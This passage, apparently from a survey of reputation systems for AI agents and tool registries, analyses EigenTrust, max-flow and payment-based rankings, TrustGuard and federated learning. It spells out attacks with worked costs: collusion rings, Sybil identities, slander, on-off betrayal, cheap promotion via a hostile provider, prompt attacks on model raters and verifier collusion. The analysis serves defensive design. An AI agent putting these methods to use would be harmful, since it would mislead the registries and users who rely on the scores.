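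A registry can give publishers less credit for easy cases by rewarding only information it did not already have. Suppose it expects 95% of well-known tools to work. Under the logarithmic score used in peer prediction, a publisher that is nearly certain and correct scores about 0.05 points more than the registry's own forecast when it endorses a good tool, and about 3.0 points more when it identifies a bad one. One correct warning therefore earns as much credit as about 58 correct endorsements. BLADE and HABIT have a similar effect, because a publisher that gives every tool the same report shows no correlation with the registry's experience. But an attacker could still release a few bad tools under other names and earn credit by warning against them.

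Keeping separate weights for different types of tool also helps, because a publisher's record on unit converters should not carry over to payment tools, where a single lie can gain the publisher far more. Since TRAVOS assumes that behaviour doesn't change, a registry using it should also let old successes fade, so that a publisher cannot rely on them indefinitely. A publisher can still behave well for as long as necessary and then lie once about a high-stakes tool. Weights learned from its past cannot detect that lie in advance, so the registry has to limit the lie's effect by capping the publisher's contribution and testing high-stakes tools itself before listing them.

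## Passing trust through a network

A tool may come from a part of the network where neither the home registry nor its usual publishers have had any dealings. The home registry's only connection to the tool may then be through a registry it knows, which trusts another registry that has used the tool.

The simplest way to use such a chain is to apply Jøsang's discount once for each link. Suppose the home registry's belief in North as a source is 0.8, North's belief in a registry called West is also 0.8, and West's belief in the tool is 0.9. The home registry's belief in the tool is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58, and most of the rest is uncertainty. This works for a single short chain. In a real network, many chains share some of their links, and if a registry combines those chains as if they were independent, it counts the shared links more than once. The methods below avoid this by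 calculating scores from many links at once.

### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a method for file-sharing networks that gives each peer a single score based on the experience of all peers.

Each peer i first subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones, which gives a net total s. It replaces negative totals with zero and divides each by the sum of them all:

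c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

The trust each peer gives out adds up to 1, so no peer gains influence by reporting a million good downloads. This normalisation also discards information. If a peer has had 30 bad downloads and no good ones from another peer, it gives that peer zero trust, the same as if they had never met. A peer that has dealt with only one mediocre provider gives that provider all its trust.

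Peers then weight one another's opinions. Suppose A gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C, and has never dealt with D. B gives D 40% of its trust and C gives D 20%, and both give the rest to A. A's indirect trust in D is

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Repeating the multiplication adds the opinions of friends of friends, and so on. After enough rounds, the scores normally stop changing, and every peer gets the same scores, whatever its starting point. These scores are an eigenvector of the table of trust shares, which gives the method its name.

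The last ingredient is a set of *pre-trusted peers*, participants whom the designer trusts from the outset, such as the network's founders. In each round, a fixed share a of all trust goes to them:

t_new = (1 − a) C^T t + a p,

where t lists the scores, C^T t passes them along the trust shares, and p divides the fixed share among the pre-trusted peers. A peer that trusts nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers. If A is the only pre-trusted peer in the example, D has rated nobody and a is 0.15, the final scores are 0.48 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.12 for D. D, which A has never met, ends up slightly ahead of C, which A knows directly.

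A peer's score can also be read as the share of time a random walker spends at that peer. At each step, the walker usually moves to another peer, chosen in proportion to the trust shares, but with probability a it jumps back to a pre-trusted peer.

Kamvar and colleagues also designed a version without a central server. Several randomly assigned peers calculate each peer's score, so a peer cannot simply report a high score for itself. If the assigned peers disagree, a majority vote settles the score.

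### The original simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks of around 100 peers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of the peers were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%. Much of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, who passed on a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

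Attackers did better when they also served good files. When malicious peers did so half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. Attackers could also divide the work, with "spies" who served only good files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who served only fakes. With spies, attackers needed about 400 good uploads to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, while attackers who mixed good and bad files themselves needed more than 1,000. The spies succeed because EigenTrust, like one of PeerTrust's two measures, treats good service as a sign of honest ratings.

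The system remained largely vulnerable to two attacks. It sent 10% of downloads to peers with a score of zero so that newcomers could get started, and an attacker could fill this group with new identities. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making identities harder to create. They proposed no defense against a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 downloads and otherwise behaves perfectly.

### Two colluders

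The simulated colluders gained little from praising one another because honest peers gave them almost no trust to begin with. The result changes once some trust leaks in. Suppose X and Y trust only each other, the honest peer B gives X 20% of its trust, and nobody else trusts either of them. If the letters stand for scores and a is 0.15, then

X = 0.85 × (0.2B + Y) and Y = 0.85X.

Adding the two equations gives

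X + Y = 0.85 × (0.2B + X + Y), so X + Y = 0.17B / 0.15 ≈ 1.13B.

Together, the pair scores more than B, although its only outside support is a fifth of B's trust. If X had rated nobody, it would have scored 0.17B. Because the colluders trust only each other, the walker moves between them until it jumps back to a pre-trusted peer, which takes 6.7 steps on average. A larger ring with the same outside support would have the same total score.

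Raising a weakens the attack. At 0.5, the pair's total falls to 0.2B, but only 12.5% of walks would get three steps from a pre-trusted peer without restarting, compared with 61% at 0.15. The scores would then contain little information about peers far from the pre-trusted ones.

Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, tested a similar attack in a simulated market. An attacker who exchanged praise with 50 Sybil identities more than doubled its own score. Pre-trusted peers were especially dangerous as attackers, because their Sybil identities had scores nine times as high as other users' Sybil identities. He also found that EigenTrust scores rose roughly in line with the number of transactions, so choosing the trader with the highest score favoured experienced traders over honest ones. His correction compares each user's score with the best scores among users who have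 received the same number of ratings.

Despite these weaknesses, pre-trusted peers make a large difference. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* simulates colluding attackers, who succeeded 3.9% of the time against EigenTrust with honest pre-trusted peers. When initial trust was spread evenly over all participants, the attackers succeeded 23.0% of the time, more often than when providers were chosen at random (14.1%).

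### Copying the whole network

This problem extends beyond EigenTrust. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no useful scoring rule can be Sybil-proof if it treats all identities alike, meaning that swapping two names only swaps their scores.

The idea of the proof is that an attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose there are ten agents and the attacker ranks eighth. The attacker creates ten new identities and has them rate one another exactly as the original ten do. The network now consists of two identical halves. Because scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, the top agent and its copy must get the same score. The attacker controls the copy, so one of the attacker's identities is tied for first place. A rule that gives everyone the same score prevents this attack, but it can't help anyone choose between agents.

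Copying everything is only the simplest attack to analyse. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, states the stronger theorem that no such rule is safe even if the attacker can add just one identity.

Traupman counts EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers as treating identities alike because everyone sees the same scores, but it is a borderline case. In a copied network, the copies of the pre-trusted peers would lack the originals' special share of trust. If no original peer trusted anyone in the copy, all its members would score zero, so the copying attack fails. The two colluders' attack still works.

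### Scores from the relying party's own position

An attacker can copy every other participant, but it cannot make the relying party start its calculation from a copy. Cheng and Friedman's theorem therefore does not apply to a score that starts from the relying party's own dealings. Such a score is not necessarily safe, because even if the home registry made itself the only pre-trusted peer in EigenTrust, X and Y would still gain from trusting only each other. The rule must also prevent trust from growing as it circulates among the attacker's identities.

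*Maximum flow* treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it carries. The subject's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the relying party through all the pipes together. Suppose the home registry trusts North with 10 units and South with 4. North trusts an agent Q with 3 units, and South trusts Q with 6. Then 3 units can reach Q through North and 4 through South, so Q scores 7.

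Q can now create 1,000 identities that trust one another with a million units each, but none of them can score more than 7, because everything that reaches them must pass through either the 3-unit pipe from North to Q or the 4-unit pipe from the home registry to South. A set of pipes that separates the relying party from the subject is called a *cut*, and the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

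Q cannot raise its own score, but it can lower a rival's. Suppose the rival scores 8, with 5 units coming directly from North and 3 through Q. If Q withdraws its trust, the rival drops to 5 and Q moves ahead. This supports Loiseau's statement that maximum flow protects an agent's score from Sybil attacks but not its rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say it protects both.

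They also identify a more serious gap. Maximum flow limits each identity separately, so all 1,000 of Q's identities could score 7. If the home registry lists any tool scoring at least 5, it would list all of them. One solution is to calculate a single flow to all candidates at once, so Q's identities must share the seven units.

### Anduin

Maximum flow needs links that are hard to fake. Ratings are often free to submit, but payments at least cost money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rank services for AI agents, without asking for ratings.

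The data come from x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request automatically. The server replies with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. From 23 March to 26 August 2026, 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin starts with the *known providers* that a buyer has already paid. It finds other buyers who have paid them, called co-users, and then the new providers, or candidates, that these co-users have paid. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to score the resulting paths from buyer to candidate. In their example, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each.

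- The *flow rating* is ordinary maximum flow. The buyer's own $4 limits the total, so the candidate scores 4.
- The *sum rating* applies the $4 limit to each co-user separately. The candidate gets 4 from one co-user and 1 from the other, and scores 5.
- The *amplified rating* multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both providers, and lets them share the resulting $8. The candidate scores 8.

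Under all three ratings, an attacker that spends m dollars at providers it does not own can raise its own service's score to at most m, however many identities it creates. It can have fake buyers pay its service any amount, because it gets the money back. But those buyers join a path only by paying one of the real buyer's known providers, and the attacker does not recover that money.

To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues took 90 days of payments and tried to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next, from an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put its service first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers. For comparison, they included a ranking by usage and *collaborative filtering*, which counts the co-users who have paid a candidate.

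| Method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating reached 23.6% when Ramji and colleagues used the logarithm of the amounts paid, which reduces the influence of large payments. It was far more accurate than usage counts but beat collaborative filtering by only about three buyers out of 813. Anduin's main advantage is that it is more expensive to attack. Taking first place under the amplified rating would cost an attacker 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering. The plain flow rating predicts poorly because many candidates tie at the limit set by the buyer's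 own spending.

The 20% figure is for the most ambitious attack. Reaching the top 25 for every buyer costs 1.3% of their spending, so an agent that picks from a long list gets much less protection than one that always takes the first result. Targeting one rich buyer is also fairly cheap. The buyer who spent the most had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291. Ignoring the cost of running the attacker's service, the attack would pay for itself if the buyer then moved slightly more than 2.3% of that $12,612 to the service. But the same attack costs $1.86 under collaborative filtering.

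### If a known provider is hostile

The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers. If it owns one, its fake buyers can pay that provider and get the money back.

Suppose a buyer has spent $10 at a provider that an attacker secretly owns. The attacker sets up 100 wallets, each of which pays $10 to that provider and $10 to the service the attacker wants to promote. Under the sum and amplified ratings, the promoted service scores 1,000. At the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use, the 200 payments cost $3.40 in fees, plus the cost of moving money between the wallets. Without the hostile provider, the same score would cost at least $1,000. The plain flow rating limits the score to 10, because the buyer spent only $10 at the hostile provider. The changes that make the other two ratings better at prediction also remove this limit.

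An attacker could meet the condition by running a cheap, useful service for a while. Each extra wallet costs 3.4 cents in payment fees and adds as much to the score as the buyer has spent at the hostile provider. The method is therefore cheaper than an honest route once the buyer has spent more than about 3.4 cents there, which is a few typical payments. A successful attack also makes the next one easier, because once the buyer pays the promoted service, it becomes a known provider that the attacker can use to promote others.

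A buyer can reduce this risk by starting paths only from providers whose work it has checked, and by removing any that later fail. Ramji and colleagues also tried weighting links by the number of different days on which payments took place. This improved prediction to 25.5% and would force attackers to wait, although a patient attacker could do so. They left this version out of their main cost comparison because a delay has no obvious dollar price.

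### Payment and quality

A payment shows that a buyer chose a service, but not that the service was good. In Anduin's data, 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have needed the service just once, while others may have been disappointed and left. Anduin counts payments from both groups as support for the provider.

The prediction test does not settle this, because it checks which provider a buyer paid next, not how the purchase turned out. If the buyer chose a bad service, ranking that service first still counts as a success. The test also covers an unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. The test used the 813 of those who also tried an established provider for the first time. A buyer with no history has no known providers, so gets no ranking.

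Still, using payments as evidence of trust avoids the shortage of ratings. Ramji and colleagues cite an audit that found fewer than 4,000 ratings on the ERC-8004 feedback registry. A relying party could use payment records to find candidates and then test them, or combine the records with reports about results.

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which combines usage and competence to assess agents in a marketplace. Each agent regularly reports how often it called another agent for a given type of task, how many calls succeeded, and their total quality, delay, cost and risk. The marketplace builds one network from usage and another from competence, runs a calculation similar to EigenTrust's on both, and merges the results. In simulations, the combination did better than usage or competence alone.

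This again depends on honest reporting. The agent that received the calls can confirm their number, which exposes a caller that invents calls on its own but not two colluders who confirm each other's invented calls. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose auditing 1–5% of the reported relationships, limiting the influence of new identities, and giving more weight to identities with a deposit or secure hardware. AgentRank-UC produces one ranking for everyone, so its resistance to Sybil identities depends more on these measures than on the ranking formula.

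### Trust earned on another topic

A single score per agent also lets trust spread from one topic to another. If a hospital's agent trusts another agent for its medical summaries, and that agent trusts an accounting tool, EigenTrust passes the hospital's trust on to the accounting tool.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* simulates an attack that exploits this, with 100 agents and five topics. The attackers first do good work in code generation, and accomplices praise them. They then move to code review and security, where they do bad work. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and the attackers' profit as a multiple of what they put in.

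| Method | Attack success | Attackers' profit |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.8% | 3.4 |
| EigenTrust, one score for all topics | 37.6% | 6.5 |
| EigenTrust, separate score for each topic | 21.6% | 3.3 |
| MG-EigenTrust | 2.9% | −0.8 |

Using one score for all topics worked much worse than choosing agents at random, even though this version had honest pre-trusted peers. The single score directed users seeking code review to agents whose record came from code generation. Using a separate score for each topic removed this harm but did no better than chance, because the attackers had no bad record in the new topic when they arrived.

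MG-EigenTrust, the paper's proposed method, runs EigenTrust separately for each topic. It replaces the fixed set of pre-trusted peers by dividing the initial trust in each topic among agents according to their deposits and their scores in other topics. Scores from similar topics count for more, and an agent whose scores vary widely between topics gets less initial trust. The system confiscates an agent's deposit when there is proof of fraud.

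Confiscation accounted for most of the protection against attacks in this experiment. Without it, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time, while removing either the adjustment for similar topics or the check for uneven scores made almost no difference. The two topics in the attack are closely related, so the simulation was a weak test of whether the method can keep unrelated topics apart. The simulation also provided the proof of fraud, which a real network would have to obtain. The false-positive rate was 55%, which would put many honest agents at risk of penalties. The results are strong evidence against carrying one score across topics, but much weaker evidence for this method as a replacement.

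*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) gives each agent a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score, and does not divide work into fixed topics. The vector's direction represents what the agent is good at, and its length represents how much trust the agent has accumulated. A language model embeds each interaction as a vector in the same space, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

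When one agent uses another, TrustFlow passes on only the part of the first agent's reputation that matches the topic of the interaction. In a simplified version with two topics, an agent with a reputation of 3 in medicine and 1 in law that hires a legal assistant can pass on at most 1, all of it in law. One version of the method calculates this as

max(0, R · e) e,

where R is the first agent's reputation and e is a vector of length 1 for the topic. As in EigenTrust, the system repeats the calculation until the reputations settle. A user's request is also a vector, so the system can rank agents by how well their reputations match it.

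Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents in eight fields, using ten search requests. Without an attack, 78% of the top five results came from the right field. This share did not change when malicious finance agents praised one another and made many calls to leading agents in the network. It fell to 74% when malicious medical agents did the same within medicine. TrustFlow cannot distinguish these attackers from honest medical agents by topic.

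This test is weak evidence of whether attackers get chosen. Ten requests with five results each make 50 places, so a drop of four percentage points amounts to two places. Seliuchenko also counted a result as correct if the agent worked in the right field, so a malicious medical agent could replace an honest one without lowering the figure. The attackers' ranks are more informative. Two malicious agents that made 148 calls between them came 39th and 42nd out of 50. That is encouraging, but a real marketplace would be much larger, and its attackers could adapt to the ranking.

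Unlike EigenTrust, TrustFlow can also subtract trust when users report an agent as malicious or as spam. In the experiments, such reports reduced two malicious agents' reputations by 60–66%. But Seliuchenko's proof that the scores settle requires

α(1 + β) < 1,

where α is the share of reputation passed on in each round and β is the weight of negative links relative to positive ones. At the usual α of 0.85, β must be below about 0.18. To keep the guarantee, TrustFlow has to give a warning less than a fifth of the weight of an otherwise equal endorsement.

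## Recognising attacks by raters and by the rated

An attack on a registry usually appears as a pattern in its data, such as a burst of praise or a run of complaints, and the operator has to work out what caused it. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and by the part of the system they exploit: the formula that defines a score, the calculation that applies the formula, or the delivery of scores to their users.

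| Attack | Attacker's goal | Part mainly attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Raise its own score | Formula |
| Whitewashing | Escape the consequences of misconduct | Formula |
| Slander | Lower someone else's score | Formula |
| Orchestrated attack | Combine several of the above | Formula, sometimes calculation and delivery |
| Denial of service | Stop the system from producing or delivering scores | Calculation and delivery |

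None of the systems in the survey had defences against all five classes of attack. The survey counts an agent that builds up a good record and then cheats as a whitewasher, even if it never changes its name. The survey has no separate class for the sale of established identities.

### Self-promotion and ballot stuffing

The crudest self-promoters invent praise for themselves. Requiring signatures and proof of interaction stops this, so more careful attackers carry out pointless transactions with accomplices or their own Sybil identities, then file positive reports backed by real receipts. Filling a record with such reports is called ballot stuffing. Colluders can produce verifiable praise faster than honest participants earn it, and can use it to outweigh genuine complaints.

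In the running example, South's record of 40 good uses and no bad ones is suspicious. If the tool worked 90% of the time for South's users, as it did for North's, the chance of 40 successes in a row would be about 1.5%. South's users may have had easier jobs, so the record is a reason to check, not proof of fraud. A maker could also easily avoid this pattern by inventing 36 successes and 4 failures, which matches North's success rate exactly and still gives a beta score of 0.88.

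Another sign is a group of raters who deal almost exclusively with one another. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) describes several collusion detectors built from a month-long log of every file transfer in a real network. Applying EigenTrust to the same data showed that traditional reputation systems have difficulty detecting colluders.

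Searching for closed groups has limits too. Finding a fully connected group of a given size is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network, and detectors rely on approximations. Colluders can also avoid forming such a group. For example, two of them may never deal with each other, but both file complaints against anyone who has criticised a third colluder.

### Honest specialists who praise one another

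Mutual praise is also normal among honest agents who do the same rare work. Suppose four agents translate Japanese patents and hire one another to check drafts, because few others can. Each gets 80% of its ratings from the other three, and nearly all those ratings are positive. One operator using four names could produce the same record, so a detector that looks only at who rated whom cannot tell the two groups apart.

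Prost measured how often honest accounts were wrongly flagged in the simulated publishing network. The system sends an account to a human examiner when an unusual pattern, such as returning most of the praise it receives, lowers the account's rank by at least ten percentage points. In one scenario, 30% of honest accounts had an unusual but legitimate trait, such as frequent reciprocation, bursts of activity or an audience within their own field. The system sent 9.5% of these accounts to an examiner, compared with 3.5% of other honest accounts.

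Even a fairly accurate collusion detector can flag more honest agents than colluders, because colluders are usually a minority. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents collude, and a detector flags 18 of them along with 5% of the honest agents. Those 49 honest agents make up 73% of the 67 agents flagged.

A detector that flags only the most unusual 2% of accounts keeps false alarms low, but if a ring makes up a tenth of the network, most of its members will go unflagged, however strange their behaviour. Prost therefore adds a fixed limit, flagging any account that returns more than half of the praise it receives. This catches rings of any size, but it also flags honest specialists above the limit.

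A registry can separate the two groups by giving flagged agents jobs whose results an outsider can check. The translators would pass, but the ring's members would pass only if they started doing good work. A flag is enough reason to test an agent, but not to penalise it before the results are in.

### Bad-mouthing

Slander, or bad-mouthing, means filing false complaints to lower a rival's score. One liar usually has little effect, so slander tends to involve a group. It may show up as a sudden cluster of complaints about one subject, as in East's 30 bad reports. Where scores are rankings, lowering a rival's rank also raises the attacker's own.

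Proof of interaction filters out complaints from people who never used the tool. P2PRep, a reputation system for file sharing, also contacts a random sample of voters to confirm their votes. This exposes forged votes but not real voters who lie. A group of raters is hardest to catch when it reports honestly about everyone except one victim. Its complaints may look the same as those from customers the victim really cheated.

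Hoffman and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off. The more strongly a score reacts to complaints, the sooner dishonest agents lose their standing, but the more damage slander does to its victims. A system that counts only praise is immune to slander, but honest participants then cannot report anyone who falsely promotes themselves.

Penalties for false complaints also have a drawback. Prost simulated assessors who stake reputation on their judgement that a paper deserves more or less credit than it has. The table shows how often they criticised the clearly overrated papers they came across.

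| Penalty for wrong criticism | Risk-neutral assessors | Strongly risk-averse assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for wrong praise | 42% | 19% |
| 1.5 times as high | 39% | 15% |
| Twice as high | 36% | 13% |

The extra penalty improved accuracy only slightly. Among risk-neutral assessors, 92% of criticisms were correct at the lowest penalty and 94% at the highest. Prost's participation figures imply that doubling the penalty suppressed roughly five correct criticisms for every wrong one.

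All of these assessors were honest, so the simulation shows the penalty's drawbacks but not how well it deters slander. A competitor who profits from a rival's fall may accept a risk that would silence a critic with nothing to gain. The competitor may also never face the penalty. In another of Prost's simulations, about 98% of honest criticisms remained unsettled, mostly for lack of independent evidence, and critics in unsettled cases got their stakes back, as a slanderer could usually expect to.

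Prost suggests letting members with little reputation make two criticisms a year with limited losses. This might bring back some of the missing criticism, but an attacker could use Sybil identities to exploit the allowance, and Prost has not tested the proposal.

### Good behaviour followed by betrayal

An agent can also earn a good record honestly and then exploit it, perhaps in repeated cycles, which is known as on-off behaviour. If every report about the agent is true, checks on raters find nothing. The evidence is a gap between the agent's recent conduct and its long-run record.

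Suppose a registry requires a beta score of at least 0.8, and an agent does 100 jobs well and then cheats on every job after that. After it has cheated 24 times, its score is 101/126, or 0.802. The 25th time takes the score below the threshold, to 0.795.

A forgetting factor of 0.9 per act makes a betrayal show up in the score faster. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.83 after one bad act and to 0.76 after two. But forgetting also lets the score recover quickly, and three good acts bring it back to 0.801.

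A patient agent can avoid dropping below the threshold. With the same forgetting factor, an agent that cheats on one job in every 12 always scores at least 0.8. If the 11 honest jobs are worth $1 each and the twelfth $1,000, this strategy is profitable. A registry can counter it by giving valuable jobs more weight or keeping a separate score for them.

### TrustGuard

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score that falls quickly and recovers slowly. Let R be an agent's average rating in the current period and H a summary of its ratings in earlier periods. The score is

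αR + βH + γ(R − H).

The weights α and β set the balance between present and past. The last term reacts to change, and its weight γ is small when conduct improves and larger when it gets worse. In one test, α was 0.1, β was 0.9, and γ was 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. H covered the previous 15 periods.

The score's recovery time depends largely on how the system calculates H. An ordinary average weights all past periods equally. A pessimistic alternative weights each period by 1/R, so a period with a rating of 0.1 counts ten times as much as a perfect one. Suppose each period is a day, and an agent with a perfect record does only one job in ten honestly for two days, then behaves perfectly again. With the weights above, its scores are as follows.

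| Day | Ordinary average | Pessimistic average |
|---|---|---|
| First bad day | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Second bad day | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| First good day | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 14th good day | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 15th good day | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 16th good day | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single good day puts the agent back above 0.8 under the ordinary average, but under the pessimistic average it recovers only once both bad days have left the 15-day memory. The score also depends heavily on γ, the weight on declines. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend setting γ higher than β, although they used 0.2 for γ and 0.9 for β in this test. If γ were 1, the score would fall to 0.01 on the first bad day.

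This severity also affects honest agents. Under the pessimistic average, a tool that fails nine jobs in ten during a one-day outage scores 0.68 for the next 15 days. Slanderers can cause the same drop by supplying nine-tenths of one day's reports. TrustGuard therefore filters ratings first, using the same similarity measure as PeerTrust. In simulations with 1,024 participants, this filter still worked when many colluded, while weighting raters by their own reputations failed with only a few colluders.

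An attacker who knows how long a reputation system keeps its records of past conduct can wait for the bad ones to expire. Srivatsa and colleagues measured attackers' net loss as the honest work the attackers did beyond what their scores reflected, minus the undeserved trust they enjoyed. When attackers switched between good and bad conduct every ten periods, their net loss was nearly five times as large with a memory of 15 periods as with a memory of five.

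TrustGuard extends the memory using little storage by keeping detailed records of recent periods and averaging older ones over spans that double in length. Eight stored numbers then cover about 256 periods. An attacker can still outlast this memory, but only with far more good behaviour. No version prevents the first betrayal, because the score changes only after customers have reported it.

### Sale of established identities

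An attacker can buy an established record instead of spending months building one. In the earlier whitewashing example, where an operator earns $1,000 a month multiplied by its agent's score, an agent with a score of 0.9 earns $400 a month more than a newcomer with a score of 0.5. If scores did not change, an honest buyer who expected ten months of business would pay up to $4,000 for the name. A buyer who planned to steal from customers might pay more.

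The sale of an account may show up as a new payment address, a different underlying model, a move into another line of work or a change in quality. Prost expects a purchased account's recent conduct to differ from its long-run conduct, so comparing the two, as TrustGuard does, might detect the sale, but Prost has not tested this. A buyer who continues the seller's work for a while would avoid the most obvious change in conduct.

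The usual defence against the sale of reputations is to make them non-transferable. This prevents open sales, but a seller can privately hand over the agent's signing key and leave the public record unchanged. Checking the operator's identity from time to time would catch some of these sales, though not the purchase of a whole company. A registry could reset the record whenever an owner declares a sale, but this gives owners a reason not to declare it.

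### Denial of service

An agent with a bad record can keep finding customers if nobody can look up the record. Attackers may overload the server that holds the scores, or join the machines that calculate them and refuse to respond. The signs are late or missing replies, especially when agents with poor scores gain business at the same time.

Reputation scores are harder to block or corrupt when several randomly chosen machines calculate and store each one, as in EigenTrust, because an attacker must disable or control more machines. The relying party still needs a rule for when no score arrives. Proceeding automatically without a score lets the attacker avoid the check, but stopping lets it halt the relying party's business. For low-risk jobs, using a recent saved copy of the scores is a reasonable compromise.

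Attackers can also benefit from delays. TrustGuard uses a third party to settle disputes over proof of transactions, and a cheat's score does not fall while that party is offline. The attackers' cost fell by 10% when the third party was offline for a time equal to 5% of the system's memory, and by 34% when it was offline for 30%.

### Campaigns that combine attacks

Hoffman and colleagues describe colluders who divide into teams. One team works honestly and supports the reputations of another, which cheats. When the cheats' scores fall too far, the teams switch roles. A third team may slander honest competitors. Each account then has a mixed but plausible record, and with enough accounts, no two need much visible contact. Investigators have to look for loosely connected clusters over long periods, which is harder than finding a closed ring.

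A system can make such campaigns more difficult by combining signals that are hard to fake at the same time. Prost tested this with a newcomer who had one strong paper and 400 endorsements from Sybil identities. When the system averaged its signals, the endorsements raised the newcomer's rank by 42 percentage points. When it used only the lowest signal, they lowered the rank by 62 points, because the system placed little trust in the endorsers. However, each simulated attack used a single tactic, and Prost says the comparison needs repeating with attackers who choose the best mix of tactics.

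Taking the lowest signal also creates a new way to attack a rival. Under that rule, 20 Sybil endorsements lowered the newcomer's rank by 60 points, so a competitor could demote an honest newcomer by giving it the same endorsements. A safer rule would ignore endorsements from untrusted accounts unless other evidence connects those accounts to the one they endorse.

### What cheap language models change

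Writing many different, plausible reviews used to take time, so repeated phrases and clumsy text helped expose fake ones. A language model can quickly write a thousand reviews with different details and styles. A well-written review is therefore now weaker evidence that someone used the product.

In Prost's simulation, a newcomer who added five generated papers gained 3 percentage points of rank under the lowest-signal rule, but one who added 20 lost 51 points. Most of the generated papers attracted no recognition, and the system penalised authors for this. However, the simulation assumes that a generated paper receives only 0.1 recognitions on average. More convincing papers, or accomplices to recognise them, would weaken the defence.

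Limits based on human effort also become less useful. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes 29 minutes to read, so a review filed after five minutes is suspicious. But a program can wait half an hour before filing. In a network of AI agents, reading quickly is not suspicious, because honest agents do it too.

Automated manipulation already occurs. Prost cites an analysis of four years of data from Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, which found a significant number of bot accounts downvoting content.

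Coordinated agents can also make their own recommendations appear correct. If a registry displays endorsed tools more prominently and counts usage as evidence of quality, an endorsement helps produce the evidence that supports it. Prost simulated endorsers who all praised the same third of papers regardless of quality. When the system judged endorsements by the number of recognitions that followed, these endorsers earned 0.2% of their stake per endorsement and honest ones lost 0.1%, a negligible difference. When it compared recognitions with the number expected from independent readers, honest endorsers gained 1.4% and coordinated ones lost 0.9%. A registry could similarly measure successes per use instead of total uses. The simulated endorsers followed fixed rules, so the results do not show how well this method works against agents that adapt.

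When language models act as raters, attackers can also target them through their input text. In tests of the Fortytwo network, Larin and colleagues added misleading or irrelevant material to prompts. Accuracy fell by 0.12% for the network of models and by 6.20% for a single model. This is good evidence that several models together resist bad input better than one, but the tests did not corrupt the models doing the ranking.

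*AgentReputation* warns that agents and the verifiers who check their work could agree on false approvals. It proposes assigning verifiers at random and cross-checking their results independently, but does not test either measure. If an attacker controls a fifth of the verifiers, three chosen independently at random will all be under its control only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single verifier. If the attacker uses easily made copies to control 60% of the verifiers, it will control all three 22% of the time and at least two of them 65% of the time.

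## Reputation weights in federated learning and model debate

A reputation usually helps someone choose a tool or partner, but it can also set how much weight each participant's contribution gets in a joint result, such as a shared model or a team's answer. A bad contribution then affects everyone who uses the result, including people who never chose to deal with the contributor.

### Federated learning

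*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, a way to train a model on data that stays on people's phones. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model before the next round. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard, and more than ten drug companies use it for drug discovery.

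If client i has n_i of the N training examples and sends the update g_i, the combined update is

g = Σ (n_i/N) g_i.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one client can set this average to any value. Suppose four honest clients with equal amounts of data send the values 2, 2, 3 and 3 for one parameter. A fifth client, also with the same amount of data, can make the average −5 by sending −35. It must know the other values to hit that target exactly, but any very large number would wreck the model.

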